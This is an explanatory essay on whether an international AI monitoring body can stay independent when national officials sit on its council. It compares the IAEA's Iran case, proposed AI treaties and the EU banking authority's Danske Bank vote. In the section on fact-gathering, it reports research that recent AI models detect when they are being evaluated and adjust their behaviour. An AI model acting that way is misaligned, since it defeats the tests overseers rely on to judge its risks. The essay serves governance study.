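# Can an international AI monitoring body be independent if national officials run it?

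## What a monitoring body does and what independence means

An international monitoring body is an organisation that checks whether states keep an agreement and reports what it finds. Such bodies already exist for nuclear material and chemical weapons, and researchers, companies and governments have proposed one for advanced AI. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers 49 proposals for new AI institutions of various kinds. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) found 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons. Some designs would leave the main decisions to national officials, including the heads of the government institutes that test AI models. Whether a body run that way can be independent depends partly on what "independent" means, and the word has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

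Most of the useful experience comes from two organisations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy and carries out checks, called safeguards, to verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its governing council, which takes the main decisions between meetings of all members, is the 35-state Board of Governors. A director general leads its permanent staff, the secretariat.

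The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, does a comparable job for the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has a conference of all member states, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat that carries out verification. In August 2026 its teams confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs left over from Syria's undeclared chemical arsenal, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

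### From declaration to decision

The IAEA's dispute with Iran went through every stage that a case can go through.

States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, obliges it to declare its nuclear material to the agency. The IAEA's secretariat then compares what a state has declared with everything else it knows. In 2019 this comparison raised questions about possible undeclared nuclear material at four undeclared places in Iran, according to the director general's report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, February 2025). Inspectors took samples at three of them in 2019 and 2020 and found uranium particles that human activity had produced. They did not return to the fourth, where extensive levelling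 in 2003 and 2004 had left nothing worth sampling.

The secretariat then had to interpret the particles. It assessed that one site, Varamin, had been a pilot plant for processing uranium ore between 1999 and 2003, and that another, Turquzabad, had stored containers that held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both. Iran replied that it had declared everything and could not discover where the particles came from. The secretariat stopped pressing for answers about the other two sites, one in January 2022 and the other by June 2023, but it did not withdraw its technical assessment of what Iran had done there.

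None of this was yet a finding, meaning a statement by the monitoring body that a state has or has not kept its obligations. In November 2024 the Board asked the director general for a comprehensive assessment, which he delivered at the end of May 2025. According to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025), he concluded that three of the places had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. On 12 June the Board adopted a resolution by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and two states not voting, according to the German broadcaster DW. The resolution, which the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) sets out in full, takes its facts from the director general's report, but the judgement that they amount to "non-compliance" is the Board's own.

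Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out how non-compliance should be handled. Inspectors report it to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct any non-compliance it finds, and reports the matter to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Statute uses "shall" for each step, and Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the procedure as automatic in theory. In Iran's case, the Board said in its resolution that it would address the timing of its report later. Fifteen months passed before it voted to report Iran, on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with eight abstentions (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026).

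The last stage takes place outside the monitoring body. The Security Council can impose sanctions, as it did after the Board reported Iran in 2006, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a decision, and two of them, Russia and China, had voted against the new referral. On 17 September they also blocked the renewal of an expert panel on the existing Iran sanctions, despite eleven votes in favour, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The referral already looked largely symbolic when the Council took it up in October, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

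Few disputes get this far. VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre, counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance in the agency's history up to that year. That leaves few cases by which to judge these procedures, and each is politically unusual.

### Four meanings of independence

In the Iran case, the agency's own employees did the checking and assessing, and government representatives made the decisions. Independence means something different for each group.

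Independence most often means freedom from instructions. Article VII.F of the IAEA Statute provides that the director general and staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any source external to the Agency", and member states promise in return not to try to influence them. This rule does not cover the governors, who represent their states on the Board. It also allows instructions from the Board, which is part of the agency and, under the same article, has authority and control over the director general. A government that may not instruct the director general may therefore still persuade a majority of the Board to do so. This is often proper, as with the November 2024 request for a full assessment of Iran, but it means that the staff's independence depends on how much freedom the Board allows them.

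Freedom from interest is separate from freedom from instructions, because a person who takes no instructions can still have a stake in the result. The Board is not free from interest. The United States was at war with Iran when it put forward the September 2026 resolution with Britain, France and Germany. Russia and China, which ABC News describes as Iran's allies, opposed the resolution. Article VI of the Statute, which sets up the Board, has no rule on recusal (stepping aside from a decision in which one has an interest). Agencies and individuals can also have interests. An agency that has licensed a reactor or cleared an AI model has its reputation tied to that decision, and so does the person who signed it.

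Independence also requires the ability to gather facts without relying on the party under examination. The IAEA has strong formal powers to do this. Its inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for nuclear material, and a state may send escorts only if the escorts do not get in the way. In practice, states can still restrict inspections. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, as its agreement allowed, and the IAEA considered that this seriously damaged its work at the enrichment plants. Since the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, and the agency cannot verify what has happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to near weapons grade.

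The samples show why first-hand evidence is worth the trouble. Iran eventually argued that sabotage had contaminated the sites. The two sides can dispute how the particles got there because inspectors collected the particles themselves. If the agency had relied on samples supplied by Iran, those samples might not have contained the particles at all.

AI is harder to monitor than nuclear material. Critics whom Hatz cites point out that AI is digital and difficult to detect, so an inspector cannot count on finding a physical trace like a uranium particle. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, adds that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and that even full access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and training logs does not solve this. Nuclear inspectors face no equivalent problem. Rost argues more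 generally that oversight requires an overseer who can evaluate what is being overseen. A monitoring body that only receives test reports from a national institute has to trust the institute's tests and may not have the means to repeat them.

Finally, a body may know something and be unable to make it public. The IAEA director general's reports on Iran go to the agency's Board marked "For official use only", and become public when the Board lifts the restriction. This took a week for the February 2025 report and twelve days for the May 2025 assessment, which was released through a clause in the IAEA resolution itself after journalists had already seen the text. Delays that short do little harm, but the Board is a council of governments, and a council with something to hide could keep a report restricted.

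### Formal and actual independence

An organisation can have all four kinds of freedom in its rules and still lack them in practice. Formal independence is protection from outside instruction written into a treaty, statute or staff rule. Actual independence is the freedom from outside instruction that an organisation shows in its conduct. Anyone can check formal independence by reading the text, but checking actual independence takes a record of conduct, preferably from cases in which somebody powerful wanted a different answer.

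The Board took fifteen months to move from its finding to its report, which shows how much practice can differ from a written rule, though this rule imposed a duty rather than a protection. France, Germany, Britain and the United States told the Board in September 2026, in a statement published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that reporting had been mandatory since June 2025. They listed the meetings at which the Board had put it off to give Iran more time. They said of the director general and his team, "They have done their job – it's time that the Board do the same." The delay may have been sensible diplomacy, and these four governments had been on the Board that chose it. Iran, Russia and China maintained that the referral had no legal basis. Either way, politics determined when the Board acted, even though the rule said "shall".

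The secretariat's independence is harder to judge from this case. The staff's assessment went against Iran, and Iran's friends on the Board disliked how others used it, which is some evidence that the staff did not answer to Iran's side. It is much weaker evidence that the staff could have resisted Washington or London, because those governments wanted the result they got.

### The official who votes on her own clearance

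Suppose a country has an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Its director has judged a new model's risks acceptable and cleared it for release. Another government complains to the international monitoring body that the tests missed a dangerous capability. The director also sits on the monitoring body's governing council, so she now has to vote on whether her own clearance was sound.

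Each meaning of independence raises a different difficulty for her. She is a public servant, so her government may tell her how to vote. Even if it doesn't, voting against the clearance means saying that her own institute was wrong. The evidence before the council probably comes from that institute, and she may have promised the developer to keep part of it secret. Even if she voted to uphold the clearance because she honestly thought the tests were good, the other governments would have no way to tell that this was her reason.

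IAEA governors have conflicts of interest too, but usually less personal ones. The American and Iranian representatives who argued before the Board in September 2026 were ambassadors, who defend decisions that other people made. When the institute director votes, she defends both her country's interest and her own professional judgement. She could step aside, but if the other members direct similar institutes and use similar tests, they will be ruling on methods they rely on themselves.

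### Why states want officials at the table

States have good reasons to want their own officials in a monitoring body. The first is that the body can't exist without states' consent. The boldest nuclear plans of the 1940s, including the Baruch Plan that the United States proposed to the United Nations, would have required nations to surrender the technology to an international organisation with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. According to the studies that Hatz reviews, these plans failed because of Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics. On one of these accounts, the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a way to lock in American dominance. A government that expects rivals to use a monitoring body against it will want a role for its own officials before it signs anything.

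Expertise is another reason to involve national officials. The IAEA Statute reserves Board seats for the ten member states most advanced in atomic technology, and an AI body would need technical expertise at least as much. Outside the company that built a frontier model, many of the people who can assess it work for national institutes.

Inspectors also depend on national officials to let them into a country, as the months of refusal in Iran show. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by requiring every member to set up a National Authority as its link to the OPCW, according to *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. A National Authority is an example of a national implementing body, the agency that carries out an international agreement at home.

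Someone must also act on a monitoring body's findings. The IAEA can call for remedies, withdraw its assistance, suspend a member's privileges and report to the Security Council, where a permanent member may veto action. It cannot close a plant, but a national regulator often can, and an official who helped reach a decision may be more willing to enforce it. This argument for involving national officials is weaker for AI safety institutes that only test and advise, because they may have no power to stop a release even in their own country.

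These reasons support different roles. An expert can give evidence without voting on the finding. A National Authority can arrange an inspection without holding a seat on the Executive Council, and a regulator can carry out a decision that others made. Consent is harder to secure without a vote, because a state may refuse to join unless its own official can vote, including on the cases where that official has the most to lose.

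## Who would sit on the AI monitoring bodies now proposed

In the autumn of 2026, governments called for international oversight of advanced AI, but none of the statements they signed specifies who would vote in the oversight body. Researchers have drafted more specific proposals. One has a council of fifteen states, another has a council of two, and a third has no council and leaves the judgement to national AI safety institutes.

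### What governments have asked for

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission issued an appeal about frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Enabling verification could mean sending the institution's own inspectors or collecting whatever test results national institutes decide to share. The Call does not mention a council, a head or a vote.

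A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that 21 countries backed the call. The original list of backers did not include the United States, China, Britain or France.

Britain and France signed a declaration on 9 November with seven other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains plans for common evaluation methods, a public repository of test results and faster sharing of incident reports. It creates no new body, and on incident reporting the signatories promise only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help".

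Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models". Guterres wants states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

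All of these texts call for independence, but mostly from the companies. The September Call says companies should accept "independent evaluation". The Paris declaration also calls for third-party evaluators, and it places developers under the oversight of "competent national authorities". Both treat national authorities as part of the solution. Neither addresses whether these authorities can judge one another's work, or what happens when one of them is at fault. Guterres's wording is broad enough to cover independence from governments as well, though he did not propose excluding their officials from oversight.

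### An American-led body and a Chinese-led one

In May 2026, OpenAI backed the idea of a global AI body that the United States would lead and China would join. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists the body's likely work as setting safety benchmarks, sharing information about risks and coordinating on high-risk uses of AI. "Lead" could mean that Washington chairs the council, picks the head, pays most of the budget or merely calls the first meeting. The difference matters because a body that one member runs is open to capture, in which those it monitors, or one powerful member, steer it for their own ends. The United States is also home to many of the companies that the body would monitor.

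China has moved faster and already has a treaty. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls it "an independent intergovernmental international organization". "Independent" describes the organisation as a legal body but not its decision-makers, because every member state has a place on the Council.

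Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, examines the Council's voting rules. The Council needs two-thirds of its members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can make a decision. With 29 members, the quorum is 20, and 14 votes would be enough if all 20 voted (Magliveras puts the figure at 13). But the agreement comes into force after only three ratifications, and with three members the quorum is two. Magliveras warns that a single vote could then decide a matter, although the other member present would have to abstain.

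This problem is limited to the early years and may never arise. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that by 10 November China had become the first of 38 founding members to approve the agreement. The bigger limitation is the organisation's list of functions, which covers matching supply with demand, building skills, aligning standards and sharing good practice, but not verification. It is not now a monitoring body, and could become one only if its members added that function.

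Kenya and South Africa signed both the Shanghai agreement and the September Call, so membership of the rival projects overlaps a little. Still, Magliveras describes the Shanghai organisation as a project that one state devised and has so far carried out, and he doubts that its promoters are much concerned with Western countries. A monitoring body would need the United States and China in the same agreement, and no government text of 2026 achieves that.

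### Fifteen states or two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has written two of the most detailed drafts. According to its *Summary* of the later draft, MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Both drafts therefore aim to prevent anyone from building such systems. Their agencies would track AI chips, monitor how data centres use them and review research, but the councils in charge would be very different.

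The draft of September 2025 would create an agency with the same three organs as the OPCW. Its Executive Council has fifteen seats. Five belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the conference of all member states elects the other ten for two-year terms, taking geographic balance into account. Every member has one vote. Most decisions require a majority, including approval of a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), but appointing or recalling the director-general requires two-thirds.

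The five permanent members get a guaranteed seat on this council but no veto. If all fifteen members vote, eight votes are enough to send inspectors to a suspected site and ten are enough to choose a director-general. The ten elected members could therefore do either even if all five permanent members objected. Eleven votes were not enough to save the Iran sanctions panel in the Security Council, but they would be enough for any decision this council can make.

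It is hard to see why the United States or China would agree to that. They would have to let inspectors into their data centres if eight other governments decided on it, most of which have no frontier AI industry to inspect.

In the draft of November 2025, the Executive Council is "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China, according to MIRI's *Summary*, because they lead the field by a substantial margin. They decide by unanimous consensus, approve challenge inspections, set the budget and appoint the director-general of a Coalition Technical Body, which serves as a secretariat. Either country can veto that body's decisions. Other countries can sign up, and the council may invite some of them to join its debates, but only council members vote.

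Under the consensus rule, the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, can each block a "challenge" inspection on their own territory. Article III, which sets up the council, does not require a member to step aside when the suspected site is its own.

The same rule changes how much freedom the director-general has. Both drafts let the director-general tighten certain limits in an emergency, such as the amount of computation a developer may use to train a model, without asking the council first. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A majority can approve it in the fifteen-seat council, but in the two-member council either government can block approval, even when the new limit restricts its own company. Dismissing the director-general also requires both governments, so one opposed by only Washington or only Beijing can serve the full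 four-year term.

This is deliberate, because the November draft relies on two rivals watching each other rather than on an independent agency. The United States and China each run their own verification, using their own intelligence services. The technical body must pass everything it receives to both of them, unfiltered. Any training run that uses more than 10^22 arithmetic operations, tiny by the standards of current frontier models, needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either can refuse. All these inspectors represent governments, and each side can trust the result because its own people helped to produce it.

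This is a more convincing way to get two hostile powers to believe each other than a promise of impartial staff, but it does little for anyone else. A third country with a complaint about an American model would have to take it to a council where the United States has a veto, and if the American and Chinese governments both wanted looser limits, no other member could stop them. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained at the November summit that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. allAfrica also reports that Guterres said 111 of the countries at a UN meeting on AI governance in July had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. The fifteen-seat draft would at least let those countries compete for election.

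### When the institutes decide

Another proposal relies on the people who already test models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews existing proposals and recommends its own "conditional AI safety treaty". AI safety institutes would set the amount of training computation above which the rules apply, and would revise it as the technology changes. They or other public bodies would test each model above that threshold during development, with access to its inner workings. The developer would have to convince them that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. If the institutes decide that it does, the member states would have to make sure that development pauses.

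National institutes are attractive candidates because they already have the skills. In 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so an institute can sometimes examine another country's model. But Britain and the United States are close allies, and the companies cooperated voluntarily. Scholefield and colleagues cite Marta Ziosi and others, who warn that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own jurisdiction. If so, the institutes would have to recognise one another's results.

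Mutual recognition brings the treaty close to the case of the institute director who votes on her own clearance. The home institute tests the model and reports that it is safe, and the other institutes have agreed in advance to accept its report. To check the result, another institute would need access to the model, and the difficulty of getting that access is why mutual recognition was needed. The British institute wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not yet serve as a "certification" that a system is safe, which is a reason to want several testers who might disagree.

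The proposal has no procedure for resolving disagreements between national institutes. It names no council, voting rule or head, and it does not explain whose view counts if the British institute considers a model too dangerous and the American one does not. It is also unclear who could stop development, because the summary gives a network of institutes "authority to pause development", while the detailed recommendations give states the final responsibility for enforcing a pause. The treaty would have to include China, which had no official national institute in early 2025. Researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that did similar work between them, and Beijing would have to choose which one would represent the country.

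Scholefield and colleagues see a limit to what national bodies can do alone. They suggest that an international institution might be better for visiting data centres and other sites, because it would reduce suspicion between states. The same reasoning seems to apply to tests of models. A rival state that doubts an institute's account of a site will probably doubt its account of a model too, and a model is harder to inspect from outside.

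### Drafts that postpone the choice

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafts a ban on AI systems above a fixed amount of training computation, but does not design the agency that would enforce it. Article VI commits states to negotiate in good faith to create one. In the meantime, they would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, and would report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council, where the American and Chinese governments could each veto action against their own developers.

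The future agency would also have an interest of its own, whoever sat on its council. It would do research on very powerful AI, and it could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that such systems could be built and used safely. Staff who have spent years on that research will want to believe they have succeeded. The IAEA also both promotes nuclear technology and controls its use, but it does not decide whether its own reactor designs are safe enough to end a worldwide ban.

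Robert Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify jurisdictions. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) contrasts this with the IAEA, which monitors individual facilities. The proposed organisation would be comparable to bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Its inspectors would check whether a country's regulator does its job, and leave individual models to the regulator.

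That means the national regulator is being examined, so its head is among the people least suited to vote on the result. Scholefield and colleagues note that the organisation could be part of the UN, a separate intergovernmental body or even a non-governmental one. If it were non-governmental, officials might not vote at all. Either way, governments would have a lot at stake, because certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A state might vote against a competitor's certificate to protect the world from bad regulation or to help its own exporters, and other members would struggle to tell which.

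The drafts with enough detail to compare line up like this. The last row is the only one that governments have signed.

| Proposal | Who decides | Voting rule | Who chooses the head | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen-seat treaty, September 2025 | Five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states | Majority; two-thirds to appoint or recall the head | The council | No single state |
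| Two-power agreement, November 2025 | The United States and China | Consensus | The council | Either government |
| Conditional AI safety treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | National AI safety institutes | None given | No head | Unclear, since states must carry out any pause |
| Compute-cap treaty (Miotti) | An agency still to be negotiated | Left to negotiation | Left to negotiation | Any permanent member, when a case goes to the Security Council |
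| World AI Cooperation Organization | All member states, with no verification role | Consensus, then two-thirds of those voting | The Council elects its own chairperson | More than a third of those voting |

### Would the heads of national institutes have seats?

None of these drafts reserves a council seat for the head of a national implementing body. Where there is a council, the seats belong to states, and each government chooses its own representative. It could send an ambassador, as many do to the IAEA, or the director of its AI safety institute. Neither of the two councils has rules that would prevent a government from sending the director, who is an obvious choice for a technical subject. An official with a personal stake in the result could therefore well sit on the council, even though no draft requires it.

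The two-power agreement also involves national representatives in another way. Each member state has to create or empower a domestic agency to enforce limits on AI research. Each also sends a representative to the technical body's Research Controls division, which decides what research is off limits and needs technical judgement more than any other division. MIRI describes these representatives as staffing the division. A government would naturally pick somebody from its domestic agency, who would then help to write the rules that the agency applies at home. Staffing the IAEA this way would breach its Statute, which forbids staff to take instructions from governments.

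The closest existing model for a council of agency heads is the international network of AI safety institutes. Its name no longer includes the word "safety", and the Paris declaration uses the present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, before the network's first meeting, the participants were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU's AI Office, but not China.

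The network's members cooperate on testing. Belfield expected it to share data, run joint tests and save companies from answering the same questions in a dozen different ways. The Dutch government's text of the Paris declaration similarly says the network can help make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible" to countries in different regions. The network does not make findings about whether states have kept their obligations, and no treaty currently sets such obligations. The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose members serve as individuals, does not make such findings either.

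Belfield would build an international agency on top of this network, in five stages. The institutes first test a new generation of models, then set up ways to share what they learn. Next, governments use the regular AI summits to bring their national rules into line. The new agency then starts to check whether companies do what they have promised, and finally it tries out inspections of data centres. Belfield points out that the IAEA also grew gradually, with early safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Belfield says much more about what each stage would involve than about who would sit on the agency. The proposal suggests an "independent secretariat" for the summits to follow up on companies' promises, but the government hosting each summit would lead it.

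Gradual growth avoids the fight over a council that a treaty conference would have on its first day, a real advantage given how far apart the fifteen-seat and two-power drafts are. But early habits tend to stay. In Belfield's account, once the institutes agree on the steps for a particular test and apply them at home, those steps are the international standard. The people who wrote the standard would then be best placed to judge whether a country had met it, and most of them would still work for the institutes whose tests were in question.

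## Councils made up of the heads of national agencies

If the heads of AI safety institutes formed the council of a monitoring body, they would have to judge one another's work. The European Union has tried this arrangement in banking. The European Banking Authority (EBA) checks whether national supervisors apply EU banking law, and the heads of those supervisors sit on the board that votes on its findings. In April 2019 the board voted on whether the Danish and Estonian supervisors had broken EU law in their oversight of Danske Bank, whose Estonian branch had handled huge sums of suspicious money. The two accused supervisors also voted, and the board rejected the finding.

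The EU has since moved decisions of this kind about money laundering to a different sort of board. In data protection, though, a council of agency heads has overruled one of its own members in some very large cases. Distinguishing between the conflicts of interest that council members face helps explain why the same kind of council behaved so differently.

### Four conflicts

The most obvious conflict of interest is that an agency head may have to judge her own agency, like the institute director who votes on her own clearance. The usual remedy is recusal. A good recusal rule bars her from the discussion as well as the vote, because a well-informed member can often influence a decision more by arguing than by casting one vote.

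The head of a national agency who sits on such a council also judges colleagues who may later judge her. If one supervisor missed an unsound bank in 2015 and another missed one in 2018, each has a reason to go easy on the other, even if they never agree to do so. The problem is worst when there are only two countries, as in the agency through which Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear plants.

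The law can forbid national officials to take instructions from their governments, but a government or an industry can apply pressure without issuing an instruction. EU law forbade board members of the European Banking Authority (EBA) to seek or take instructions from any government. In 2021 the EBA's chair, José Manuel Campa, argued against publishing how individual members had voted. He wrote in the *EBA Reply to Complaint 615/2021/MAS* (2021) that board members feared more "national pressure on them from the financial sector and other stakeholders". His argument for confidentiality is also good evidence that the ban on instructions had not ended the pressure.

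The last conflict arises because a council of agency heads usually gets its evidence from their agencies, so a head can shape a finding by deciding what her agency sends. The European Court of Auditors' *EU efforts to fight money laundering in the banking sector are fragmented* (2021) gives an example from a related part of EU financial supervision. In early 2019, national supervisors agreed to share information about money laundering with the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks. Between January and November of that year, they sent the central bank nothing through the regular annual exchange, although they did send some information on request or on their own initiative.

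The agreement was new, and in the following seven months the regular exchange produced 152 sets of information on 110 banks. Even then, some supervisors shared whole inspection reports and others only summaries, and they scored risk on different scales. These differences need not be deliberate, but a council that relied on such material would still struggle to tell a careful supervisor from one that had merely sent a reassuring summary.

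### When it pays to spare a colleague

The second conflict is the hardest to see from outside, and a small calculation shows how it works. Suppose a council member has to vote on a colleague's agency and the evidence is against it. An accurate finding is worth something to her, because it makes supervision better and protects the council's reputation. But if her own agency comes before the council one day, the people she has offended may take their revenge. A member who weighs only these two things will spare her colleague when

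*p* × *C* > *V*

where *p* is the chance that her own agency will face a finding, *C* is what retaliation would then cost her, and *V* is the value to her of an accurate finding now.

If *p* is 20 per cent, *C* is 50 points and *V* is 6 points, the expected loss from retaliation is 10 points. This is more than *V*, so she spares her colleague. These numbers, like all those in the table, are illustrative.

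A recusal rule would stop an agency head from voting on his own case, but a colleague who does vote would still have a reason to go easy on him. When her agency comes up for review, he and his friends on the council will be voting. Recusal may even make her a little more dependent on their goodwill, since she can no longer vote for herself.

| Illustrative situation | *p* | *C* | *p* × *C* | *V* | What she does |
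|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recusal rule | 20% | 50 | 10 | 6 | Spares her colleague |
| Recusal rule | 20% | 50 | 10 | 6 | Spares her colleague |
| Her agency will rarely face a finding | 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 6 | Votes for the finding |
| Only one colleague would retaliate | 20% | 5 | 1 | 6 | Votes for the finding |
| The error harms her own country | 20% | 50 | 10 | 25 | Votes for the finding |

The fourth row is a reason not to be too cynical about large councils. An offended colleague has only one vote, which seldom decides anything on a board of more than twenty members. *C* is large only if members share an understanding that they don't condemn each other, or if they can retaliate in other ways, for example over committee seats or cooperation on joint cases.

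A secret ballot would lower *C* as well, because nobody would know whom to punish. The EBA's board used one in February 2019 to choose its new chair. The drawback of a secret ballot on findings is that the public could never learn whether a member had voted for her country's interest or on the evidence.

### The Danske Bank vote

About €200 billion of suspicious transactions passed through Danske's Estonian branch between 2007 and 2015, according to Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA's Proposal* (2021). In September 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked the EBA to investigate the Estonian and Danish supervisors. The EBA opened a formal investigation on 18 February 2019 and then had two months to reach a decision.

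The procedure had three stages. The EBA's staff investigated. A panel of the EBA's chair and six board members from countries not involved in the case then decided whether to propose a finding, and the full board voted. When the EBA asked board members to volunteer for the panel, the call "did not generate any interest", according to the February minutes in the European Banking Authority's *Board of Supervisors meeting* (2019). Members may have been busy, or reluctant to spend several weeks building a case against a colleague.

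The EBA eventually filled the panel. EBA staff identified four breaches of EU law between 2007 and 2014, under three directives on banking and money laundering, and the panel sent the board a draft recommendation. The European Court of Auditors found written evidence of attempts to lobby panel members while they were deliberating, but did not name the lobbyists or show that they had changed anyone's mind. EU law already prohibited public bodies from trying to influence board members, but the EBA's detailed rules did not cover approaches to panel members by others on the board. The EBA replied that it had advised panel members, when necessary, not to accept such approaches.

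The board met in Paris on 16 April. The Danish and Estonian members each made a presentation, then joined the vote. Only France supported the finding. Thirteen countries, including Denmark and Estonia, opposed it, and the other fourteen abstained or were absent, according to MLex's *Danske laundering probe saw Danish, Estonian supervisors vote on their own case* (2021). Vixio counts twelve abstentions, including Germany, Ireland and Britain.

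The two accused supervisors did not decide the result. Without them, the finding would still have lost by eleven votes to one, as the Danish FSA (2019), Denmark's financial supervisor, correctly pointed out shortly after the vote. The rule that would have excluded Denmark and Estonia would have made the decision look better without changing it.

Six national supervisors sat on the panel that put forward the draft finding, but it received only one national vote, so at least five of them did not vote for their own panel's draft. Some panel members complained at the meeting about the short timetable and about how little part the panel had played in assessing the Danish and Estonian replies. The published evidence doesn't show whether the members who didn't support the draft honestly changed their minds after listening to the two supervisors or gave in to lobbying.

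### Did the board have a point?

The rejecting members gave serious legal reasons. Many of them did not think the relevant duties were "clear and unconditional", according to the European Banking Authority's letter to the Commission, *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law under Article 17* (2019). A supervisor can only breach a duty that the law defines. The directives in question set minimum standards, which countries turned into national rules in different ways, so poor supervision under them may not be illegal.

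Members also worried about judging conduct from 2007 to 2014 by the standards of 2019. The European Banking Authority's *Board of Supervisors meeting* (2019), the minutes from April, lists several more objections. Many members thought the two authorities had cooperated well. Some thought the draft relied too heavily on information from a country outside the EU. Others would have preferred a peer review or a report on lessons learned, which could have criticised the supervision without calling it unlawful. But several members accepted that, with hindsight, both authorities had failed in some respects.

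One member answered that the procedure was not a criminal trial. It led to recommendations for better supervision, so the board did not need to treat the finding as a punishment. This seems a fair reply to the worry about old cases, but it does not answer the first objection, because the recommendation still had to be based on a breach of law.

Jesper Berg, the head of the Danish supervisor, later told MLex that the "massive vote" against the proposal showed there had been no breach. The vote is weaker evidence than a vote by outsiders would have been, because the board's members all ran agencies that could face the same charge. According to the minutes, some of them said that other supervisors whose banks had failed could face similar criticism. This may have been a sincere objection to judging with hindsight, since every supervisor misses something eventually. It is also what members might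 say if they were worried about their own agencies. The members had other ties to one another as well. At the same meeting, the board approved Berg for a second term on the EBA's Management Board.

Agency heads can still rule against an agency, however, as this board had done nine months earlier. In July 2018 it found that Malta's Financial Intelligence Analysis Unit had breached EU law in its supervision of Pilatus Bank. The Maltese board member voted in that case too, but he worked for a different Maltese authority, so the other members were not judging a colleague's agency. This may have made the vote easier, or the evidence may have been stronger, but two cases are too few to tell.

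The vote's effect on later cases may matter more than the vote itself. The Commission had sent the EBA two more requests about money laundering, and the EBA declined to investigate either, replying after 13 months in one case and 26 in the other. It said that, after the Danske decision, an investigation had no substantial prospect of success. By 2021, eleven years after it received its powers, the EBA had made one positive finding on money laundering and had never opened such an investigation on its own initiative. The European Court of Auditors concluded that the EBA had become reluctant to use the procedure. The EBA blamed limited resources and complicated cases, and pointed to the Maltese finding as proof that the procedure could work. Still, staff have little reason to prepare findings when their council is known to reject them, and most of this influence on later cases never appears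 in a voting record.

### What the new recusal rule changed

At the time of the Danske vote, the EBA's 2011 rules of procedure barred members from voting when they had a "material conflict", but the EBA did not apply this rule to a member whose own agency was accused. It explained that the Commission had advised, when the EU was setting up the EBA, that the law was not meant to exclude any member from any vote.

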